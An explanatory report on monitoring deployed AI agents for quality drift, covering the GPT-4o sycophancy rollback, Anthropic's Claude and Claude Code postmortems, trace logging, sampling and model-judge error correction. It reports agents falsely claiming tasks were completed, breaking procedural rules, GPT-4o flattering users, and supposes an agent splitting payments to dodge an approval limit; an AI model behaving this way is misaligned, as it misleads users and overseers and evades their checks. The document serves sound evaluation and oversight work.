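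The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started right away. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days, which is fast, probably because every user of the default model got the update and anyone could see the flattery in a single conversation.

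OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. The company didn't go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If evaluators had compared the April version with the March one, they would have measured only the increase in flattery and missed the flattery already present in March.

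Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even on qualitative evidence alone. It also began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, planned an optional early-testing phase for users, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. Sycophancy testing was already feasible, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

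### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces weeks of poor answers from Claude to three faults in the systems that serve it. The faults affected users even though nobody had released a new model.

| Fault | Began | Affected | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4: 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August | 4 September, with the rollout continuing after that |
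| A wrong server setting produced stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August, Sonnet 4 until 2 September | 2 September |
| A compiler bug corrupted the choice of the next word | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic couldn't tell their reports apart from the normal variation in feedback and opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become frequent and persistent. It deployed a fix 30 days after the routing fault began.

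The jump from 0.8% to 16% came from a load-balancing change on 29 August, which altered how the system spread requests across servers and sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. Complaints spiked the same day, but the engineers did not immediately connect them to the change. It was routine and had nothing to do with the model, so its entry in a change log would have looked harmless and been of limited use in finding the cause.

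Anthropic had been using benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks and canary releases. It says the evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, if a fault puts a stray character into a line of code, the agent can run the code, read the error message and correct the line. A grader who looks only at the finished program records a success, although the trace contains an extra failed step. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary so much by chance that a small decline doesn't stand out.

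Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit how and when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. This protects customers, but it kept engineers from seeing many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce.

The faults also overlapped, so the complaints contradicted one another. One person might find Thai characters in an English answer while another got an answer that was just worse than usual. A customer using Claude through Google Cloud would probably have noticed nothing, because misrouting there affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests. Routing was also "sticky", meaning that follow-ups to a misrouted request were likely to go to the same wrong server. Some people therefore got repeated bad answers while their colleagues had no trouble.

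About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. A misrouting rate of 0.8% can affect that many users because people send many messages. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30).

The compiler bug was especially hard to reproduce. Claude writes by giving every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, discarding the least likely ones and picking at random from the rest. On Google's TPU chips, some of these calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. Sometimes that token was dropped altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers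 fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also hidden a second bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. This method sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together). The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change whether the bug appeared.

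Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added tests for unexpected characters. It also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. Continuous evaluation seems the most important of these measures for the routing fault, which depended on how real traffic moved between servers. Customers can run a similar check from outside by sending the same test prompts at intervals.

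### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the harness. The models' weights stayed the same, and the changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting that influences how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. Internal evaluations had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic accepted that trade and told users about it in a dialog box, so this decline was at least partly approved. The evaluations couldn't show how much users would mind, and people soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most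 users stayed on medium, and on 7 April it restored the high default.

The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made its previous edits. Engineers wrote code to clear old reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper and faster. By mistake, the code cleared it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. With the same bug, the refund agent might turn down a claim and, when the customer replied more than an hour later, have lost its reasons for doing so.

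This code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and use by Anthropic's own staff. Some staff were not using the public build, and two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. The engineers took over a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

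Resumed sessions, which Anthropic calls a "corner case", can be one person's normal way of working even if they are rare across all users. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 of them open on one computer and estimated spending more time prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

The third change came on 16 April with the release of Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. The team's evaluations had shown no regressions over several weeks of internal testing. During the later investigation, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

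Anthropic began looking into user reports of a decline in Claude Code in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its own use of the product reproduced the problems. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, writes that Anthropic's early messages implied nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Anthropic rejects the charge that it wasn't transparent. Some users suspected that it was saving computing power, but the company says it never intentionally degrades its models.

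The most systematic outside evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that she audited 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching first to editing first. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that her count of cases in which Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day.

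Laurenzo was less successful in finding the cause. She pointed to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that this update changed only the display. Saved transcripts no longer contained the reasoning, so an analysis of them could easily suggest that the model had stopped thinking. He named two other changes that could have reduced its thinking: a February default that let the model decide how long to think, and the move to medium effort, which he still defended as a "sweet spot". Outsiders with good traces can evidently detect a change in behaviour, but explaining it is much harder when they can't see the reasoning or the company's release history.

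Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public build, to run a broad set of evaluations on every model whenever it edits the system prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. It also ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. Given enough surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is promising, but it comes from one bug that the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer wrongly flags sound code.

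### How averages hide a serious fault

The routing fault and the bug in resumed sessions affected only some requests, so an average over all requests understates how badly those requests were affected.

Suppose a hypothetical agent succeeds on 90% of requests, and a fault cuts its success rate to 60% on the requests affected. If the fault affects a share e of requests, the overall success rate is 0.9 − 0.3e. With 0.8% of requests affected, as at the start of the routing fault, the overall rate falls by only 0.24 percentage points, to 89.76%. With 16% affected, it falls by 4.8 points, to 85.2%.

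Zarathu's *2 sided equality* gives a standard formula for the number of observations needed to compare two proportions. With two groups of equal size, for example runs from before and after a change, it is

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of scored runs in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. α is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and 1 − β, the power, is the chance of detecting a real change of this size. The z terms are the matching cut-off points of the normal distribution. For 5% two-sided significance and 80% power they are 1.96 and 0.84, which makes the first factor about 7.85. At 0.8% exposure,

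n ≈ 7.85 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8976 × 0.1024) / 0.0024² ≈ 248,000.

| Share of requests affected | Success rate after the fault | Scored runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 89.76% | about 248,000 |
| 5% | 88.5% | about 6,700 |
| 16% | 85.2% | about 740 |
| 50% | 75% | about 97 |
| 100% | 60% | about 29 |

The formula squares the difference between the groups, so halving the exposure roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. At 10,000 runs a month, the shop would need more than two years after the fault began to collect 248,000 runs.

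Separating the traffic into slices by server type removes the dilution. Suppose an engineer at the provider records which type of server handled each request, and compares short requests on the long-input servers with short requests on the ordinary ones. Every request in the first slice is affected, so the last row of the table applies and 29 runs from each slice are enough. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power*, a published table for the same kind of comparison, gives 33. At 0.8% exposure, about 3,600 requests would include 29 affected ones, and the engineer can ignore most of the rest. Traffic the size of the shop's would supply the 3,600 requests in about 11 days.

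Grouping sessions by age can help engineers find the bug in resumed sessions. Comparing resumed sessions with fresh ones could mislead, because people may leave a session open for a day when the task is hard. It is safer to compare resumed sessions before and after 26 March, and to do the same for fresh sessions as a check. If only the resumed sessions got worse, the fault is probably in how the agent handles them.

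Slicing works only when the trace records the right attribute. The shop can record session age, prompt version and type of complaint, but only the provider knows which server answered. The formula also assumes that runs are independent. With sticky routing, 29 requests from one session are closer to one observation than to 29, so an evaluator should count sessions.

Checking many slices also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent slices and a 5% false alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. Dividing the 5% rate by 20 brings that chance below 5% but raises the number of runs needed in a fully affected slice from 29 to 55, which is still far fewer than 248,000.

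*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes OpenAI's investigation in October 2025, when users complained that Codex was getting worse. The team compared hourly user retention across hardware, server clusters, program versions, operating systems and times of day, and ran evaluations on each type of hardware. Some older machines performed slightly worse, so the team removed them. A new feedback command let engineers trace a complaint to the hardware involved. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They found no single large cause, and attributed the complaints to a mixture of small faults and changes in how people used Codex.

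Slicing does not help when a change affects everybody, as the length limit in Claude Code's prompt did. The evaluator then needs more runs or tasks more likely to expose the fault. Reliably detecting a drop from a usual score of 90% to 87% would take about 1,770 independent runs per version. Running both versions on the same tasks can lower that number, but a suite of 50 tasks would probably still miss the change.

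### How common such failures are

Three published cases from two companies are not enough to estimate how often a harmful change gets through testing. That would require knowing how many changes the companies released and how many of those did harm. OpenAI says it released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, but it isn't clear whether one or two of them were too flattering. Even if only one was, and the five are a fair sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72% (95% confidence interval). Neither company gives the total number of server and harness changes. The share of bad changes that the tests catch can't be estimated from these cases either, because companies rarely write about releases they stopped.

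These cases are not a representative sample, because each became public after many users complained and the company decided to explain itself. Anthropic says it doesn't usually share this much technical detail about its infrastructure. The explanations come from the companies responsible, and outsiders can check only parts of them. InfoQ reports that one user still found the length instructions in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced their removal.

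Investigations can also miss faults. johnzfitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* dates one Codex fault to a release on 1 October 2025. OpenAI published the results of its investigation on 31 October without identifying the fault, and johnzfitch reported the cause on 8 January 2026, 99 days after the release. This is the finder's own account, but it suggests that the delays in the three main cases, from a few days to about a month, may be shorter than is typical. Measured delays also leave out faults that nobody has found.

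In all three cases, the warning came largely from people who read the output and disliked it. But many agents work without anyone reading their output as they go. One commenter quoted by InfoQ says that in automated pipelines a drop in quality goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". Customers do read every reply from the refund agent, but one who gets $60 for a kettle instead of the correct $10 voucher is unlikely to report it.

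## What is recorded from a running agent and how it is scored

Customers rarely report overpayments, so the shop has to find them in its own records, which contain only what its software logged at the time.

### The trace of one run

The table lists the fields in the trace of the run with the cracked kettle. For each field, the last column gives a question the shop couldn't answer later without it.

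| Field | In the kettle run | What stays unknown without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run ID, session ID and time | First run in its session, 3 March, 10:14 | Whether trouble began after a release, or only in resumed sessions |
| Model version | A dated snapshot | Whether a new model caused a change |
| Prompt version | A hash of the system prompt | Whether somebody edited the prompt |
| Tool definitions and settings | Refund tool version 7, high reasoning effort | Whether the agent changed or its tools did |
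| Customer's messages | A complaint and a photograph | Whether the mix of requests moved |
| Tool calls and arguments | Look up order, read policy, refund $60 | Whether the agent skipped a step or paid the wrong sum |
| Tool results | Delivered four days ago; payment confirmed | Whether the agent misread good data or trusted bad data |
| Memory read and written | One note about an earlier kettle | Whether a stored note tipped the decision |
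| Approvals | None needed below $100 | Whether staff authorised an exception |
| Outcome | $60 in the payment system's ledger | Whether the promised refund exists |

Tool results take up a lot of space, but they are worth recording because they can show why an agent's behaviour changed. Suppose the shop kept only the agent's calls. When the courier began marking parcels as late sooner, the shop would see more vouchers but not the reason, and an engineer might waste a week looking for a fault in the prompt.

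A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and it changes if even one character is altered. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, recommend that banks compare the hash of the prompt in use with the registered one at every call and suspend the agent if they differ. They also recommend keeping a tamper-evident log, typically for seven years, that risk staff can read without going through the business unit. A hash shows that the prompt changed but not how, so the shop also has to keep every version of the prompt.

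An operator needs to record the exact model version that answered, because the name the agent requested may be an alias. Google Cloud's *Continuous evaluation with online monitors* lists what one commercial product requires from an agent's log: the agent's name and description, a conversation ID, the input and output messages, the system prompt and the tool definitions. The list doesn't include a model version, so an operator should check that the log contains one.

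The shop can't record some fields, such as which server handled a request or reasoning that the provider hides, and privacy limits what it can keep of the rest. One compromise is to keep the versions, tool names and amounts from every run for years and delete the full text after a few months. After that, the shop can rescore an old run with a better judge only if it has kept the full text for a lawful reason.

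### What each signal can reveal

The shop can calculate signals from its traces and compare them with the baseline, but each signal can change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

| Signal | What a change can reveal | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool choice and order | Skipped look-ups, a new way of working | A new tool list, different requests |
| Arguments | Larger refunds, wrong order numbers | Dearer goods |
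| Retries and loops | An agent that is stuck or misreads errors | A slow or faulty tool |
| Refusals and hand-offs to staff | A more cautious or less willing model | More requests outside the policy |
| Length, time and cost | More or less reasoning, padding | Longer complaints, provider prices, busy servers |
| Permission requests | An agent that has become timid or has stopped asking | New permission settings, more orders above $100 |
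| Task outcome | Wrong or missing refunds | A payment outage, a new refund policy |
| User corrections | Mistakes that the other signals miss | New customers, a more visible complaint button |
| Stated reasoning | New grounds for the same decision | A new model's style, or a provider that shortens the reasoning |

Software can count tools, arguments and retries without judging quality, so the shop can measure them in every run. Comparing two signals can also rule out many causes other than a change in the agent. An average refund that climbs from $38 to $45 may only mean that customers bought more expensive kettles, and dividing each refund by the order price removes that effect. A rise in retries is probably the payment system's fault if its error messages rise too, but the agent is the more likely cause if every tool responds normally.

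Some signals can change in the same way whether the agent is getting better or worse. Customers may correct the agent less often because it makes better decisions, or because it grants more improper refunds, which nobody complains about. Fewer permission requests save staff time, but they may also mean that the agent is splitting payments to stay under the approval limit.

The shop has to take the task outcome from the payment system, not from the agent's last message. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 benchmark runs by customer-service agents from eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent told the customer that it had done the job when it had not. This happened in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. These are benchmark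 tasks, so the shop's own share could be quite different, but the shop can measure it easily by checking what the agent told each customer against the ledger.

### The same results by a different route

An agent's results can stay stable while the way it reaches them changes. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj imagine a lending agent that still approves 73% of applications, but for different reasons, which a dishonest applicant could exploit. The refund agent might likewise keep refunding 60% of damage complaints but base its decisions on how angry the customer sounds and ignore the photograph. The refund rate would look normal until customers discovered that sounding angry gets them refunds.

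*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) scores a run's route by comparing the tools it used with those that appear in more than half of the successful runs at the same task. The score is the number of tools in both sets divided by the number in either. If successful runs normally use the order look-up, the policy and the refund tool, a run that skips the look-up scores 2/3. A run that uses all three but issues the refund before looking up the order still scores 1, because the measure ignores sequence. The researchers left sequence out because they found that it added noise without making the measure more sensitive. A shop that wants to catch refunds issued before the order is checked needs a separate rule.

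Agents quite often reach correct results by a faulty route, at least on benchmarks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines 58 customer-service runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved a perfect outcome score. In 48 of them (83%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule. By far the most common breach was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which is probably harmless. Advani cites related work by Cao and colleagues, who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of reported successes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which studies agents that operate a screen, counts 126 successful runs that never left the expected path but still wasted steps in a loop.

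Tool records wouldn't expose the lending agent, which may call the same tools in the same order as before. Its written reasoning might. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj convert the reasoning from each run into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They average the vectors from at least 50 to 500 validation runs, depending on how risky the agent is, to get a baseline g, and average those from recent runs to get p. The drift is

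D = 1 − cos(g, p),

which is 0 when the two averages point the same way. In their test, this measure flagged all seven agents with changed reasoning and none of the ten others. But no agent did any reasoning in that test. The vectors were synthetic, and the researchers had shifted seven sets of them by a large amount. They also warn that a model's written reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how it reached its answer. A large shift is therefore a reason to read some traces. A new model can shift the vectors too, so they discard the baseline whenever the model changes.

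### Composite drift scores

Some researchers combine many signals into a single number. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index for multi-agent systems. The index has twelve components in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
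| Tool use | 0.25 | How often the agents use each tool; order of calls; values of arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages needed per handover; whether agents keep to their roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Variation in length; new kinds of error; rate of human intervention |

Each component runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable. The index averages the three components in each group, multiplies each average by its weight and adds up the results. Rath takes the first 20 interactions as the baseline and calculates the index over windows of 50. An agent counts as drifting when its index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

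Rath reports that, across 847 simulated workflows, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. The labels for right and wrong answers also came from the simulation. The figures follow from Rath's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often or how fast real agents drift.

The weights cause a problem whatever the data, because an agent could switch to different tools, in a different order, with different amounts, and not count as drifting unless something else changed too. If the three tool-use components all fall to 0 and everything else stays at 1, the index is 0.30 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.75, which is not below the threshold. A single agent like the shop's also has nothing to enter under coordination. Twenty observations make a poor baseline, since a refund rate of 60% measured on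 20 runs has a margin of error of about plus or minus 21 percentage points. The twelve components are a reasonable checklist, but the shop would learn more by separately plotting those that apply to it.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector of "persona drift" in coding agents, such as forgetting a user's instructions during a long session. An operator writes short sentences describing good habits ("I check the deploy by curl-ing the live URL") and bad ones. The software converts these sentences and each new user prompt into vectors. The score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good habits minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. If the score is below −0.032, the software adds an alert to the agent's context.

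The detector scores only the user's messages, so it can detect a change in the mix of requests but not in how the agent handles them. If the agent began to refund 90% of damage complaints while customers kept writing the same messages, the score wouldn't change.

Wang's best-known figure, an AUROC of 0.92 (guessing would give 0.5), comes from 100 hand-written prompts. In the final round of tuning, Wang rephrased ten prompts that the detector had got wrong and added them to the list of bad habits, which raised the score on the same 100 prompts from 0.84 to 0.92. Wang acknowledges this contamination. The abstract gives 0.83 for a separate set of prompts from real sessions, but according to the section on that set, the numbers are still to come. It would therefore be unwise to rely on either the 0.92 or the 0.83.

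Wang also tested whether the alerts help. Six models answered 20 problematic prompts each, with and without an alert, and another model graded the answers. The average grade was 0.830 without the alert and 0.840 with it, a difference well within chance. The improvement was significant at the 5% level on one criterion, resisting invented history, but because four criteria were tested, that result may also be chance.

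### Choosing which runs to score

Signals that only need counting can cover every run, but judging quality takes a strong model or a person, and people's time is scarcer. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) paid $0.00156 for each call to a strong judge, with about 600 tokens of input. At that price, judging all 10,000 of the shop's monthly runs would cost about $16, and a provider with 10 million runs would pay $15,600. Agent traces can be many times longer, which would raise the cost.

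About every ten minutes, Google Cloud's product samples recent traces that match the operator's filters, scores them with a model, and writes the scores back to the logs and charts. The operator sets the percentage of traffic to score and a cap for each round. If the cap takes effect only at busy times, runs at those times are less likely to be sampled, and a plain average of the scores gives quiet hours too much weight.

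Under uniform sampling, every run has the same chance of selection, so the fault rate in the sample is a fair estimate of the rate in all traffic. But if the shop judges 1,000 of its 10,000 runs, it has only a 10% chance of judging the one with the double payment.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, argue that a single accuracy figure hides the difference between a badly rewritten meeting note, which the user can fix, and an unauthorised action on a customer's account. They multiply the probability of each kind of failure by its cost when that cost is monetary, as with an erroneous refund, and set hard limits for harms that have no price. The same reasoning suggests reading more of the runs that could do the most damage.

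Suppose 500 of the month's 10,000 runs involve more than one payment or a sum above $80. Of these, 8% are faulty, compared with 2% of the other 9,500, so the true fault rate is (40 + 190)/10,000 = 2.3%. The shop judges all 500 risky runs and a random 500 of the rest. A perfect judge should find 40 faults in the first group and about 10 in the second, or 50 in 1,000. If the shop reports this result without adjusting for how it chose the runs, it will give a fault rate of 5%, more than double the true rate.

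To correct this, the shop divides each fault by the run's chance of selection:

fault rate = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ

N is the number of runs in the month, yᵢ is 1 if sampled run i is faulty and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the run's chance of selection. Each sampled run counts 1/πᵢ times. Risky runs are always selected, so each counts once, while an ordinary run has a 500/9,500, or 1 in 19, chance and counts 19 times. The estimated fault rate is (40 × 1 + 10 × 19)/10,000 = 2.3%. Its standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 under uniform sampling, but the shop reads all 40 faulty risky runs rather than about four. The method works only if every run has some chance of selection and the trace records that chance.

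Li's experiments also support slicing traffic. When Li introduced a mild decline in one topic of a stream of chat answers, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected it at any of three sampling rates, but separate monitors for each topic detected it at the same rates.

### How well model judges read traces

The kettle run was an ordinary one, selected by the random draw. A model judge now receives the trace, the refund policy and three questions: did the agent look up the order before paying, does the policy allow a refund here, and is the amount right? The judge returns yes to all three, with reasons, and passes the run. The shop stores the result with the trace, the versions of the judge and the questions, and the run's weight of 19. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* also advises operators to tag every model and configuration change, so they can match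 a shift in scores to its cause, and to have people periodically review the automated scores.

Judges do best with narrow, explicit questions. *iPrefBench* (2026) reports 95.7% agreement between a judge and human annotators on individual criteria, across 100 runs by agents that operate a phone. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports a similar kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 for judges that had a list of subgoals, but from only 20 runs with 73 subgoals in total.

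Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance, which can make plain agreement misleading. In *AgentLTL* (2026), a judge and a formal check agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces about whether the agent had evidence for its answer. The judge marked 6.4% of the answers as supported and the check marked 20.9%, so two raters guessing at those rates would agree 0.064 × 0.209 + 0.936 × 0.791 = 75.4% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.776 − 0.754)/(1 − 0.754) = 0.09. Some of the disagreement between the judge and the check arises because the judge applied a stricter standard. If 4% of the refund agent's runs are faulty, a judge could reach 96% agreement by passing every run.

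*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) finds that automated judges agree strongly with people on specific checks, such as whether a coding agent read files it shouldn't have, but less on whether the agent followed its instructions throughout a long log. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares six judging methods, using five underlying models, on 931 phone-agent runs. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Human annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time before discussing their differences, so the best judges were probably close to a single human annotator. Elaborate methods did no better than showing the judge the task and a series of screenshots. Of two underlying models examined more closely, one tended to fail good runs and the other to pass bad ones. An operator that switches from the first to the second may see its agent's scores rise even if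 the agent hasn't changed.

Judge models do worst at detecting agents that falsely claim success. Advani asked five judge models to tell such runs from real successes, using five different prompts and, in one condition, the full task specification. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65. The judges tended to believe a confident closing message. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models, so a judge today may do better. The shop doesn't need a judge for this, since the ledger shows whether a run succeeded. *BabelJudge* (2026) warns of other weaknesses when judges compare traces, including a preference for longer runs and a failure to notice wrong tool arguments or calls to tools that don't exist.

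Letting the judge see the agent's steps helps if the judge is good enough. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests this on agent runs with planted faults.

| Judge | Caught: wrong tool | Caught: invented argument | False alarms on clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the outcome | 34% | 34% | 33% |
| Checks each step, model with 14 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Checks each step, model with 8 billion parameters | 100% | 94% | 100% |
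| Fixed rules | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The outcome-only judge flagged about a third of runs whether or not they contained one of these faults, so its verdicts were almost useless for detecting them. The smaller step-by-step judge caught nearly all the faults, but only because it flagged nearly everything it checked. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the larger judge's perfect score is not a reason to expect the same in production.

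A good judge also helps only if its scores are used. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied script-generated conversations with a deployed agent that takes orders for a coffee brand. Human reviewers found nine recurring problems in one batch, of which the automated quality gate caught two. In a larger batch they confirmed 23 defects, and the gate caught none. The gate wasn't connected to the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule.

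The judge flagged a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. It could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it had no category for a mishandled confirmation or a wrong basket. It filed 113 of the 114 notes about such problems under "brand voice". Some of those notes may have been false alarms, but the easiest fix was to add the missing categories and connect the scores to the gate.

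### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even a decent judge gives a biased fault rate. Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable runs that it passes. The flagged runs are a mixture of real faults and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges:

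true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 6% of the refund agent's runs, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The true fault rate is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%. Only about half of the flagged runs are faulty. If the shop sampled runs by risk, it has to reweight the flags before applying the formula. If the judge's error rates differ between risky and ordinary runs, the shop should correct each group separately.

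The shop learns the judge's error rates by having people label some runs that the judge has also scored. With too few labels, the correction is nearly useless. With 1,000 judged runs and labels for 100 faulty and 100 acceptable ones, the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use puts the true fault rate between 0% and about 8.5%. Labelling 1,000 acceptable runs instead of 100 narrows this to between roughly 1.5% and 6.3%. Labelling more faulty runs would hardly help, because when faults are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity (the share of acceptable runs it correctly passes).

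If staff have to label 1,100 runs, they could label 1,100 random ones and ignore the judge. The margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points either way, which is smaller than the corrected estimate's. The judge is worth using only when the shop can reuse the same labels month after month, which requires the judge's error rates to stay the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this correction can go wrong when the judged model changes. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, measures how much better the judge is than guessing. On biology exam questions, one judge scored 0.38 on this measure when grading one model and 0.09 when grading another. Dividing by 0.09 magnifies every error about elevenfold. In one comparison, using the same judge error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model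 was worse. The study used exam answers rather than agent traces, but the same problem applies when the shop moves its agent to a new model, so it should label a fresh sample before trusting the corrected rate.

The formula also fails when a judge flags nothing. For a gate like the one on the coffee agent, with a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, the formula gives 0/0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can recover the true rate in that case, so it has to come from human review.

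### When the judge changes

The judge is usually a rented model too, and its provider can update it. Suppose an update cuts its specificity from 0.97 to 0.95 while the refund agent doesn't change and 3.9% of its runs are still faulty. The flagged rate rises from 6% to 0.80 × 0.039 + 0.05 × 0.961 = 7.9%, and the shop may well roll back an agent that hasn't changed. Correcting for the judge's old error rates gives 6.4%, which is still well above the true 3.9%. Using the new specificity gives 3.9% again, but the shop has to know that the specificity changed.

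The direction of such a shift is hard to predict. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, replaced three judges with their successors and had old and new versions score the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, contrary to the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Gemma's results were too uncertain to show a direction. The new Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, though it wrote a specific justification for each one. Selecting the top 30% of proposals by its scores instead of its predecessor's would have changed 59% of the selection.

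Each failure needs a different repair. If all scores move by the same amount, the operator can recalibrate. If the order of the runs changes, the operator has to rescore the old ones, because no adjustment to the old scores can restore the order. If the scores bunch together as Mistral's did, the operator shouldn't use the new judge for that task. Zhang and Yang found that about 200 scoring calls on a fixed set of examples were enough to identify the failure. Mistral's scores didn't bunch together when the same model reviewed code, so the shop would need to run this check on refund traces.

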